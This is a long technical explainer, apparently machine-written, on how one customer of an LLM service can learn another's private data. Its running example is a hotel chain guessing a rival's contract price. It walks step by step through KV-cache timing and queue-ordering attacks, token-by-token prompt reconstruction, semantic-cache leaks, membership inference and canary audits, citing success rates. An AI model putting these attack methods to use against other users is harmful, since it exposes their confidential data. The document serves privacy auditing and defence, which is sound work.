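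Birch pastes in its copy with a rate of €95. The server reuses Cedar's results up to the price, then processes the remaining 4,000 or so tokens. Birch tries €96 and €97, and the same thing happens. When it tries €98, the whole contract matches, and the reply starts about 300 milliseconds sooner. If Birch is sure the rate is a whole number between €85 and €115, it needs at most 31 guesses.

Most of the time difference comes from the standard clauses after the price. If the price were in the last line, a correct guess would add at most one block to the match, which is much harder to detect. Any other difference also ends the match. Birch can fill in Cedar's name, but it may also have to guess the number of rooms. If enough standard text separates the two blanks, Birch can work them out one at a time. If they are in the same line, it may have to try every combination, or 1,240 guesses for 31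 prices and 40 room counts.

Birch can also reliably test each guess only once, because sending a guess puts it in the cache. A second attempt would be fast whether or not Cedar had ever used that price. If the assistant begins every prompt with the asking customer's name, Birch's prompts differ from Cedar's from the start, so they never match.

### Reconstructing prompts on test servers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, recovered whole prompts one token at a time. They attacked SGLang, another open-source serving program, which at the time by default prioritized the waiting request with the longest match in the cache. The attack relies on the order of the replies instead of their timing. Sun and Xiao report that SGLang now takes requests in order of arrival by default, so the attack would need a server that still uses the older setting.

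A model on the attacker's own computer suggests likely next tokens in the victim's prompt. The attacker sends a group of identical filler requests, then one request for each suggestion, then more of the same filler. The first filler requests put their text in the cache. The server handles requests with the longest cached match first, so the rest of the filler goes ahead of any wrong guess. A correct guess has an equally long match with the victim's prompt, so its reply arrives between the two groups of filler. The attacker adds that token to the recovered text and repeats the process.

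The attacker needs only an ordinary account but must know how the server orders requests and how the model splits text into tokens, which providers usually publish. The victim's prompt also has to stay in the memory of the same graphics processor (GPU) throughout the attack.

On a test server running Llama 2 13B, the attack succeeded for 95% of prompts when the attacker knew nothing about them, 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the customer's entries, and 98% when the attacker knew the entries and wanted the template. These rates are averages over three collections of prompts and include partial recoveries. Without prior knowledge, the attack completely recovered only 56 of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts, the type closest to Cedar's contract. When the attacker knew the template, the attack recovered all the entries in 170 of 180.

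Recovering those entries took an average of 3,115 guesses, not counting the filler, but some took far fewer. In one example, 60 requests revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height. Unusual words were the main obstacle. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with some.

In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of guesses needed by training the attacker's model on the victim's subject. They fine-tuned it on public questions and answers from the same field, then trained it further on the terms it predicted worst, since these often carry the sensitive information. The table shows the share of prompts that the attack recovered within 1,000 requests, using a model with 3 billion weights.

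| Victim's questions | Without the extra training | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 2% | 90% |
| Medical exams | 37% | 55% |
| Medical research | 3% | 31% |

For the financial questions, the average number of requests per token fell from 241 to 19, a factor of 12.48. These gains depend on training data very similar to the victim's questions. When the attacker trained on medical research and the victim asked medical exam questions, the reduction in requests shrank from 49% to 28%. Training on finance made the attack on medical research questions take 54% more requests than no training.

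A competitor such as Birch is in a good position to do this because it has its own hotel contracts to train on. That would help it predict the wording of Cedar's contract much more than the price. To find the price, Birch may still have to try most of the plausible rates, however well it knows the business.

### The audit of commercial providers

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford tested whether commercial services shared caches between customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They sent a prompt of random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the reply. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for completely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

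Researchers detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into lists of numbers. Its chat model shared a cache only within a customer's organization, as did Anthropic's, and both companies had said so in their documentation. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation.

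The audit shows that the conditions for a leak existed at real services, but not that a rival could easily exploit them. The prompts were 5,000 tokens long, and detection became much less reliable below about 1,000. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover unknown prompts token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect a match only one token longer.

A service can also share a cache without a clear difference in response times. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, although the researchers couldn't detect any effect on response times. The counts showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. If users had shared a cache, an attacker could have used the counts to tell whether someone else had sent the same text.

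### Busy servers

Other customers' traffic makes response times harder to interpret. Abu Bakar (2026) measured this on a live vLLM server in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*. With only the server's normal traffic, the cached prompt got the faster reply in 79% of paired tests, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With two programs sending extra requests, this fell to 63%, and adding more programs made no detectable difference. Wu and colleagues also recovered less of each prompt once they simulated more than 200 users, even though 200 users together sent less than one request a second. In their case, the extra requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory.

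Sun and Xiao found a more reliable signal after these results had made busy servers look fairly safe. A server processes requests in the order they arrive, up to a fixed number of tokens per step. When part of a prompt is in the cache, the server skips that work, and every request waiting behind it moves forward. Birch can therefore test a guess by sending small requests of its own before and after it and checking in which step each of them finishes, without timing the reply to the guess.

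Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity. They scored each method by the share of cached texts it identified minus the share of new texts it wrongly reported as cached. For texts of 256 tokens or more, a single test scored at least 0.98 out of 1. For texts of 1,024 tokens, timing the guess itself scored at most 0.19 when the server ran at a quarter or half of its capacity.

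The attack weakened at higher loads and across several servers. At three quarters of capacity, the score was between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the victim's text was often no longer in the cache. With four servers receiving requests in turn, a single test for a 1,024-token text scored no more than 0.11, because it usually reached the wrong server. Many services save computation by sending each request to the server that has already cached its opening text. This raised the score to between 0.60 and 0.71.

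If the error rates are like those measured at up to half capacity, Birch could test all 31 prices for Cedar's contract with about 620 requests. If Cedar's real price is among them and the contract is still in the cache, a positive result would be right about 96% of the time, or at least 84% if the true false-alarm rate is as high as the sample allows. Birch would need direct access to the model's programming interface, because a chat window probably wouldn't let it send requests in such a precise burst.

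The same method can reveal which stored document an assistant has looked up. Sun and Xiao had a victim ask questions about a collection of Wikipedia articles, then tested which of four passages the assistant had fetched first. They identified the correct passage 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time on a server at half capacity. The attacker had to know when the victim asked and, as in the contract example, could only test text it already had.

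### Where providers separate customers

Most commercial services now separate their caches by customer, but they don't all define a customer the same way. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the documented limits. OpenAI separates caches by organization. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organization, when customers buy from it directly, but only by organization when they buy through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Sun and colleagues found no sharing between customers in any valid test of the automatic cache for Google's Gemini models. According to Sun and Xiao, providers say they keep cached text for between five minutes and 24 hours.

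These limits may not help the hotels. The company that sells them the assistant probably rents its model from a provider such as OpenAI. If the company sends all six chains' requests through one account, the provider treats the chains as one customer.

Sun and colleagues found this problem at OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models. One OpenRouter account could detect another's cached text on 12 of the 28 popular models they examined. One more showed no sharing on the route they tested, and the rest were inconclusive or untested. Many of these services report the number of cached tokens in each reply, so an attacker doesn't need to measure response times. On one reseller's route, the researchers recovered eight secret words in a row with 258 requests, though they already knew four possibilities for each word.

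The hotels' provider could give each chain its own Anthropic workspace, since an organization can have up to 100. With OpenAI, the provider would need a separate organization for each chain, which customers can't simply buy online, or it could attach a different cache key to each chain's requests. Using different keys stopped the sharing in all three of Sun and colleagues' tests, but OpenAI offers the key for directing traffic and doesn't guarantee that it keeps customers separate.

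### Caches that store answers

A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for similar questions. The software turns each question into a list of numbers, as it does when searching documents, and if the list is close enough to an earlier question's, it returns that question's answer. Suppose Cedar's manager asks what the airline pays for crew rooms, and the assistant replies that it pays €98 until June. If Birch's manager then asks nearly the same thing, a shared semantic cache may return Cedar's answer word for word.

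A semantic cache can leak Cedar's stored answer word for word to its rival Birch by accident. Birch only has to ask a similar question, which competitors are likely to do anyway. To learn Cedar's price from a KV cache, Birch would have to submit the right price in exactly the right text. Requiring a closer match in the semantic cache would prevent some of these leaks, but not when managers at the two companies use the same words.

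*Cache Sharing in LLM serving system* notes that a stored answer arrives almost at once. Even if the answer is harmless, Birch can tell from its speed that somebody asked a similar question before. The provider can prevent both problems by giving each chain its own semantic cache, as it does with documents and memory. It could still share answers that involve no customer's data, such as how to reset a password.

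### Separate caches, shared openings and delays

To separate KV caches, a provider can mix a secret value for each customer into the code of the first block. All later codes depend on the first, so Birch's blocks can no longer match Cedar's even when the text is identical. vLLM already supports this, but the server must then process and store common text separately for each customer.

The cost of separating customers' caches depends on how much text the customers have in common. Sun and colleagues modeled 3,000 public chats that each began with one of five long sets of standard instructions. With fully separate caches, processing the text cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as with a shared cache.

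Six hotel chains would probably add much less overhead than that. Most of the overhead in the model comes from processing the same instructions separately for thousands of users. If the hotels' assistant has 2,000 tokens of standard instructions, they have to be processed once for each chain, which takes about 0.14 seconds on Sun and Xiao's GPU. Each chain can then reuse its own copy all day if it stays busy. At Wu and colleagues' rough figure of one megabyte per token, six copies take up 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 for one shared copy, though newer models need less.

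A provider can avoid most of this cost by sharing only the standard instructions and keeping everything after them private. In Sun and colleagues' model, this raised processing costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. If the private part starts at the beginning of a new block, Birch could learn only that someone had recently used the assistant. Otherwise, the last shared block will contain some private text.

Other systems try to share more by using software to decide what is sensitive. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), keeps new text private until a detector clears it, and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as separate caches did. *CachePrune* (2026) describes a system that finds and shares harmless passages within a prompt. But a detector that recognizes phone numbers may not flag a room rate, and Sun and Xiao point out that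 a rival can still test for anything the system shares. For a pricing assistant, sharing only a short list of approved standard texts seems much safer.

Gu and colleagues suggested delaying replies that use the cache until they take as long as the others, which would still save the provider computing time. Sun and Xiao showed that this fails if the server uses the saved time to start the next request sooner. Even when they perfectly disguised the timing of the reply to the attacker's guess, their attack scored between 0.96 and 0.99, because the requests queued behind it still finished early.

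Adding random delays to every reply works only if the delays are long. One proposal used random variation of about 20 milliseconds, which left the score above 0.98 on a busy server. Sun and Xiao had to delay replies by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the text, to bring the score down to 0.1 on an idle server. At the upper end, the delay is far longer than the time the cache could save.

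The trade-off between speed and privacy in a shared cache is provably unavoidable. If a customer's replies speed up because of text that other customers sent, the customer can use the speedup to learn something about that text. A shared cache that leaks nothing can therefore save the provider money, but it can't make anyone's replies faster than separate caches would.

### Why the other safeguards don't help

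Differential privacy during training doesn't help, because Cedar's contract enters the cache after training, when the manager pastes it into a prompt. The server stores and reuses the resulting numbers the same way however the provider trained the model.

A minimum age for training data or published statistics doesn't cover the cache either. Cached text is at most about a day old, so a rival who detects it learns what Cedar is working on now. A provider could apply a three-month minimum to the cache, but no text stays there that long, so the rule would ban sharing cached text between customers.

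A threshold on published averages does not affect response times. A provider could instead share a text only after several accounts have sent it, which would keep Cedar's contract private as long as only Cedar had used it. But Birch could open enough accounts to reach the minimum and send its guess from each. If Cedar later sent the same text, Cedar's request would use the shared copy and finish early, and so would Birch's requests waiting behind it. Sun and Xiao describe this attack on a version of the rule that keeps the minimum secret and chooses it at random. Birch would have to know roughly when Cedar would send the contract, which it might if the airline had given both chains the same deadline.

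## How to test whether one customer's data leaks to another

Gu and colleagues audited commercial caches by sending random text from one account and checking whether another account could detect it. Similar tests work on the other paths between customers. A successful attack proves that a leak exists, but a failed one only limits what that attacker could have learned. If 300 independent requests reveal no planted secret, the true rate of leaking replies to that kind of request is probably below 1%, but a different kind might still succeed. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed unusually private in tests by Nasr and colleagues until they found prompts that made it emit training data.

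### Planting secrets

The hotels' provider could test its service by planting canaries, or made-up secrets, like this:

1. **Draw the secrets.** Write a sentence such as "The reference number of the crew contract is", followed by a random six-digit number. Draw 200 numbers and randomly choose 100 of them to plant.
2. **Plant them as one tenant.** Put them in the account of Cedar or an invented seventh chain, using different numbers for the training files, the stored documents and the assistant's memory.
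3. **Run the service normally.** Train the model with the usual settings and leave every safeguard on.
4. **Query as another tenant.** Log in as Birch and try both ordinary requests and the best known attacks.
5. **Compare.** Count how many planted numbers came out, and how many of the 100 unplanted ones did.

The last step is necessary because models invent numbers. If Birch's replies contain 10,000 different six-digit numbers, then by luck about one will match a planted number and about one will match an unplanted number. Twelve matches with planted numbers and only one with an unplanted number would be strong evidence of a leak, and the tester could tell from the matching numbers which path they took. Mehta's test of chat summaries also searched for planted strings, but only in the published text.

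A model can store a secret without readily repeating it. To detect this, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure. The tester lists every value the secret could have had, computes the probability the model gives each one, and ranks them from most to least likely. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

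There are a million six-digit numbers. If the planted one ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000 − log₂ 1 = 19.93, or about 20 bits. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) uses the same example. If the number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits, and a rival who could see the ranking would need 1,000 guesses to find it, instead of an average of about 500,000 without the ranking.

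If the model has memorized nothing, a canary is equally likely to have any rank. Half of all canaries then have an exposure of 1 bit or less, and about one in a thousand reaches 10 bits. Reporting only the highest of several results makes a high exposure by chance more likely. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* reports the highest exposure among ten canaries, and the best of ten would reach 5 bits 27% of the time with no memorization.

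Cedar's crew rate would make a poor canary. There are only 31 whole-euro prices from €85 to €115, so the highest possible exposure is about 5 bits. The right price would rank first by luck about once in 31 tests, and it might also rank first because it is the usual market rate.

Carlini and colleagues showed that simply asking a model for a secret can miss one it has memorized. They planted a nine-digit number in a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. The number ranked first among a billion candidates. But it began with a 2, and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so taking the model's top choice at each step would have produced a different number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still ranks candidates because ranking can detect slight memorization when the model's replies show none.

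To rank candidates, the tester needs the model's probabilities, which the provider has but Birch may not. The provider should therefore rank the candidates to see what the weights contain, and also check the model's replies to see what a rival could get with the same prompts.

The results depend heavily on the training data. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by planting random phrases among about a billion sequences. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached only about 10 bits, too little for their extraction methods to recover it. In a translation model trained on just 100,000 sentence pairs, a phrase planted once reached about 10 bits, and the model completely memorized one planted four times. Both models were older and much smaller than today's language models, but the hotels' fine-tuning data would be closer in size to the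 translation dataset.

### Testing whether a model trained on a record

Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, works on real records as well as canaries. Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it trains on, so an attacker can look for records with unusually high probabilities. But a model also gives high probabilities to ordinary sentences it has never seen. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, correct for this by subtracting the original model's result:

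score = ln P(record, fine-tuned model) − ln P(record, original model)

Suppose Cedar's contract scores 15. Fine-tuning on hotel contracts raises the scores of all hotel contracts, so the tester also has to score some that were not in the training data. If 1% of those score above 12, a threshold of 12 flags Cedar's contract with a false-positive rate of 1%. The true-positive rate is the share of contracts in the training data that score above that threshold.

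Stronger attacks set a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of data, so about half of the models train on any given record. From their results, the attacker estimates what to expect from a model that trained on the record and from one that didn't. The score is the probability of the target model's result if it trained on the record, divided by the probability of that result if it didn't.

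Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to test this attack at a larger scale than before in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They measured success as the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models that went over a typical amount of data once, this chance ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Ten passes over the same data raised it from 0.57 to 0.80 for one model, which suggests fine-tuning with several passes carries more risk.

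An attack's average success rate can be close to 0.5 even when some records are completely exposed. Suppose an attack always recognizes 10 of Cedar's 1,000 contracts and guesses at random on the rest. Its average success rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely better than guessing. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it finds about 11 contracts, while guessing alone would find about one. A tester should therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate and look at which records the attack finds.

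The records that are easiest to detect as training data may still be hard to extract. Of the 1,000 records that one of Hayes and colleagues' attacks scored highest, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from random guessing. Extracting even the easiest of those 713 with a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Whether the attack detected a record could also change with the order of the training data or the particular model attacked, so the provider should repeat the test on each new version of the assistant.

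Birch can test for a record only if it already has the text. This is less of an obstacle with a standard contract, because Birch can fill in each plausible price and see which version scores highest. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes a newer attack that nearly doubles the detection accuracy of earlier ones, so a provider can't assume that an older test covers current attacks.

### Choosing a fair comparison

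A badly chosen comparison can make a model appear to leak data when it doesn't. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program whose output never depends on its training data. If a tester compares books from before 2020, which were in the training data, with books from after 2023, which weren't, the tester can tell the groups apart by vocabulary alone. A careless tester would conclude that the program leaks its training data. The hotels' provider would make the same mistake if it compared the contracts in its training data with contracts the chains signed later.

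Planting records at random avoids this problem, just as assigning patients at random does in medical trials. For audits where nobody planted records before training, Cebere and colleagues estimate how well the records' features predict which group each record belongs to, then correct the audit result accordingly. The correction works only if the two groups' features overlap enough.

A tester may also find suitable random strings already in the data. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi, 2025) uses cryptographic keys, hashes and shortened web addresses, and generates new ones in the same format for comparison. If Cedar's booking software assigns random reference numbers, Cedar could use them the same way, even if it hadn't planted any strings.

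### From a successful attack to epsilon

An audit can turn the success of an attack into a lower limit on epsilon. The limit in differential privacy covers every possible result, including the attack flagging a record, so if δ is zero,

true-positive rate ≤ eᵋ × false-positive rate

and therefore ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate). An attack that finds 20% of the records at a 1% false-positive rate shows that ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0.

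The same reasoning, applied to records the attack labels as not in the training data, gives a second lower limit: ε ≥ ln((1 − false-positive rate) / (1 − true-positive rate)). *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits systems that put private examples in a model's context window, uses the larger of the two limits. In the example, the second limit is only 0.2. But for an attack that flags 99% of the training records and half of the others, the first limit is 0.7 and the second is 3.9.

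These limits assume that the tester knows the true rates. Suppose the attack flags the record in 200 of 1,000 training runs that include it and in 10 of 1,000 that don't. The true rates could plausibly be as close as 17.6% and 1.8%, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 2.3. That would still be enough to show that a provider's promise of ε = 1 was false, perhaps because the software sampled the data incorrectly.

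Training a large language model 2,000 times is too expensive, so auditors plant many canaries in a single run and count the attacker's correct guesses about which ones they planted. The number of guesses limits how large an ε they can demonstrate. At ε = 3, an attacker can be right up to 95% of the time, which gives it nearly a 1% chance of getting 100 guesses right in a row. So even if all 100 guesses are right, auditors can't show with 99% confidence that ε is much above 3.

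### Audits of language models

The choice of canary can decide whether an audit finds anything. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) planted canaries that each ended in a single secret token, and compared several ways of choosing that token. The secret token followed ordinary text in the tests without differential privacy, and a string of random tokens in the audits of models trained with it. The table shows their results for a small Qwen model trained without differential privacy, and for four GPT-2 training runs with a guarantee of ε = 4.

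| Secret token | Canaries found in Qwen at a 1% false-positive rate | Average lower limit on ε for GPT-2, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% | 0.09 |
| Rare in the training data | 15.0% | 0.49 |
| Rarely follows the token before it | 19.2% | 0.54 |
| New, used nowhere else | 49.6% | 0.97 |

A provider that tested the Qwen model only with canaries made of random tokens would have missed most of the leakage. When Panda and colleagues trained that model to predict all of the text, as in pre-training, the attack found 13.2% of the canaries with new tokens but only 0.8% of the random ones, which is no better than guessing. But in a small Llama model, the attack found more of the random canaries (44%) than of those with new tokens (28%).

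The GPT-2 results also show that a low audit figure proves little. All four runs had the same guarantee, but the average ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 depending only on the choice of canary. When the model saw each canary only about once, even the best canaries gave a limit of zero.

Mitchell and colleagues audited a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, by training an adapter on the Enron emails. They had the original model write 6,000 invented emails, using a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often, and planted half of them in the training data as canaries. These were easier to detect than real emails or random strings. To get a clear signal, the team usually planted each canary ten times, so canaries made up 6.4% of the training data. A real customer's document would often appear fewer times, although a crew rate that recurs in invoices might appear that often.

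Mitchell and colleagues then tested whether the model's generated text also leaked the canaries. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails and trained a second model on them. The second model gave higher probabilities to planted canaries than to unplanted ones, and it could complete some of the planted ones. A canary can slightly influence many emails without appearing in any of them, so a search for copied text would miss this kind of leak. Birch could try the same attack by collecting many of the assistant's answers, although it would learn less than someone with access to the model. Testers may need different canaries here, since *The Canary's Echo* reports that canaries designed for attacks on a model work less well when an attacker sees only its generated text.

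Mitchell and colleagues describe a good audit result as "necessary but often insufficient" for calling a model private, and also recommend formal methods such as DP-SGD. Another limit is that a canary tests only the privacy unit it imitates. One planted contract can test a promise about single records, but to test a promise about all of a tenant's data, the provider would have to randomly include or leave out the whole dataset of an invented hotel chain. A reliable result would require dozens of invented chains. With only six real ones, most of the training data would be fake, and the audited model would differ from the one the hotels use.

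### Telling a leak from an invention

Real leaks rarely come with a planted secret and a comparison group. In August 2026, a player of a small game called Operation Octo asked Google's Gemini about future updates, and it named an unreleased character, "Vantage Tripod". The developer said the name existed only in a private Google Doc, according to InternetUA's *Gemini міг злити приватні дані з Google Docs* (2026). Google denied training Gemini's underlying models on private documents and said that links to documents could be indexed only if somebody had published them. The developer replied that he had never shared the document.

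The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and TechRadar's *Is Google Gemini trained on Google docs?* calls the situation "far from clear-cut". An exact two-word name is hard to guess, but the odds depend on how many names Gemini produced and whether the game's existing characters have similar names. TechSpot's *Google's AI somehow knew a game secret* (2026) notes that the player had asked Gemini several questions. The developer may have forgotten an earlier mention of the name in a chat or a game file, or Google may have had a fault it didn't know about.

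A second developer, known as kallico, asked both Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for ideas for her game. She found that Gemini's ideas closely matched her private design document, whereas Claude's were generic. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models differ in many ways besides their access to Google's services, and one conversation with each reveals little about how much their answers normally vary. Gemini could also have read the document with her permission if she had connected it to her Google account, which would not be a leak to anyone else.

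A better test would use one service and two unrelated accounts. The developer could put one randomly generated name in a private document and write another only on paper. After a few weeks, a friend could use the other account to ask Gemini about new characters many times and count how often each name appears. If only the name from the document came up, it probably wouldn't be by chance. If neither did, the test wouldn't show whether the original case was a leak, because Google might have fixed a fault in the meantime.

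The provider needs to know how often the assistant would write Cedar's €98 price without training on Cedar's contracts. Suppose a version trained without them writes €98 in 3% of draft crew agreements. If the current version writes it in 5 of 100 drafts, that is weak evidence of a leak, because chance alone would produce 5 or more about 18% of the time. If it writes €98 in 30 of 100, the result would be very hard to explain without Cedar's data.

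### Testing price recommendations

A canary test can't detect a leak in which no secret appears as text. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) shows that ranking candidates does work for some models that don't write text, such as those that predict where people will travel, but a room-price recommendation doesn't normally contain a rival's occupancy. To find a leak through these recommendations, the tester can change one hotel chain's private data, keep everything else the same, and measure how another chain's recommendations change.

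If the software uses the data at runtime, the tester only has to change the data and run it again. For example, the provider could run Birch's recommendations with Cedar's occupancy at 71% and then at 61%, without changing Cedar's public prices. If the software always gives the same answer for the same inputs, any difference shows that Cedar's private data affected Birch's price. If Birch's price stays the same, the provider should try other values, because the software might respond only when Cedar is more than 90% full. It should compare single nights as well as the average, since an increase on one night can cancel out a decrease on another.

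If the model was trained on Cedar's data, the provider has to retrain it with that data changed to test for a leak. But two models trained on identical data may still recommend different prices. Suppose the recommendation for a given night typically varies by €3 between training runs, and changing Cedar's data moves it by €1.50. The provider would need about 63 runs with each version of Cedar's data to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is feasible for a small model that predicts bookings, but far too expensive for a large language model.

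A detectable effect isn't always useful to a rival. *ContextLeak* offers a way to measure how useful it is. Its auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to replace one entry in the data, runs the system, and tries to guess the toss from the output. If a coin toss decided between the two versions of Cedar's data, Birch could guess the right one from a single recommendation only about 60% of the time. If the €3 variation were instead drawn independently for each recommendation, Birch could guess correctly about 91% of the time by averaging 30 recommendations.

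The provider can also measure directly how well Birch could estimate Cedar's occupancy. It could run the system many times with different realistic occupancy figures for Cedar, train a predictor on half of the runs to estimate those figures from Birch's recommendations, and test it on the other half. It should also give the predictor everything Birch already knows, such as public prices and Birch's own bookings, and compare the predictor's error with and without the recommendations.
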